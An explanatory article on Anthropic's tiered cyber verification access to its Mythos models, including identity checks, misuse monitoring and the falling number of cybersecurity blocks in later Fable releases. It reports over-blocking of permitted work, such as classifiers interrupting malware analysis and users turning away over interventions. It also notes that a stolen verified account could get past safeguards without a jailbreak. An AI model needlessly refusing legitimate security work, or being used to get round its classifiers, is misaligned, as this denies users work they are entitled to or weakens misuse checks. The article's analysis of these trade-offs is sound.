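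Anthropic previously had one level of verified access for its Opus and Sonnet models, while members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 6 October 2026) announced three tiers that all include Mythos. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the terms.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
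| Defense Access | Sorting and confirming flaws, malware analysis, incident response | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Exploit development, authorised penetration testing | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

The line between confirming a flaw and exploiting it now also separates the first two tiers. An independent researcher can get Defense Access by proving their identity and describing their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In-house teams that want Red Team Access must also show evidence of their expertise and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated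 malicious purpose.

Identity checks make verified accounts a new target, because a criminal who steals one may not need a jailbreak. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require login methods that resist phishing and will no longer allow long-lived access keys.

When Fable 5 returned, Moussouris predicted that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. The October tiers partly address this concern. Anthropic's earlier *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also did so in part, by letting Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security and offering $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. But according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company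 may still turn down an organisation if it can't confirm what the organisation does, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

### Changes since July

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

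Fable 5.2 followed in November, and its cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% in early testing. Combining the two figures would give a total drop of about 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), but the true drop is probably different because the first figure applies only to some users.

For unverified users, Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit generation and penetration testing, and Opus 4.8 still answers in its place. The rules for other work are less settled. Under the October help page, everyone may look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but a model has no obvious way to check who owns a file, and anyone can download open-source code. According to the same page, the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, although in July Anthropic listed taking malware apart to study it as benign.

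Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. Fewer blocks could mean the classifiers have become more precise, or that Anthropic has accepted more risk by narrowing the safety margin. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many requests each version blocked and how many dangerous ones it missed.
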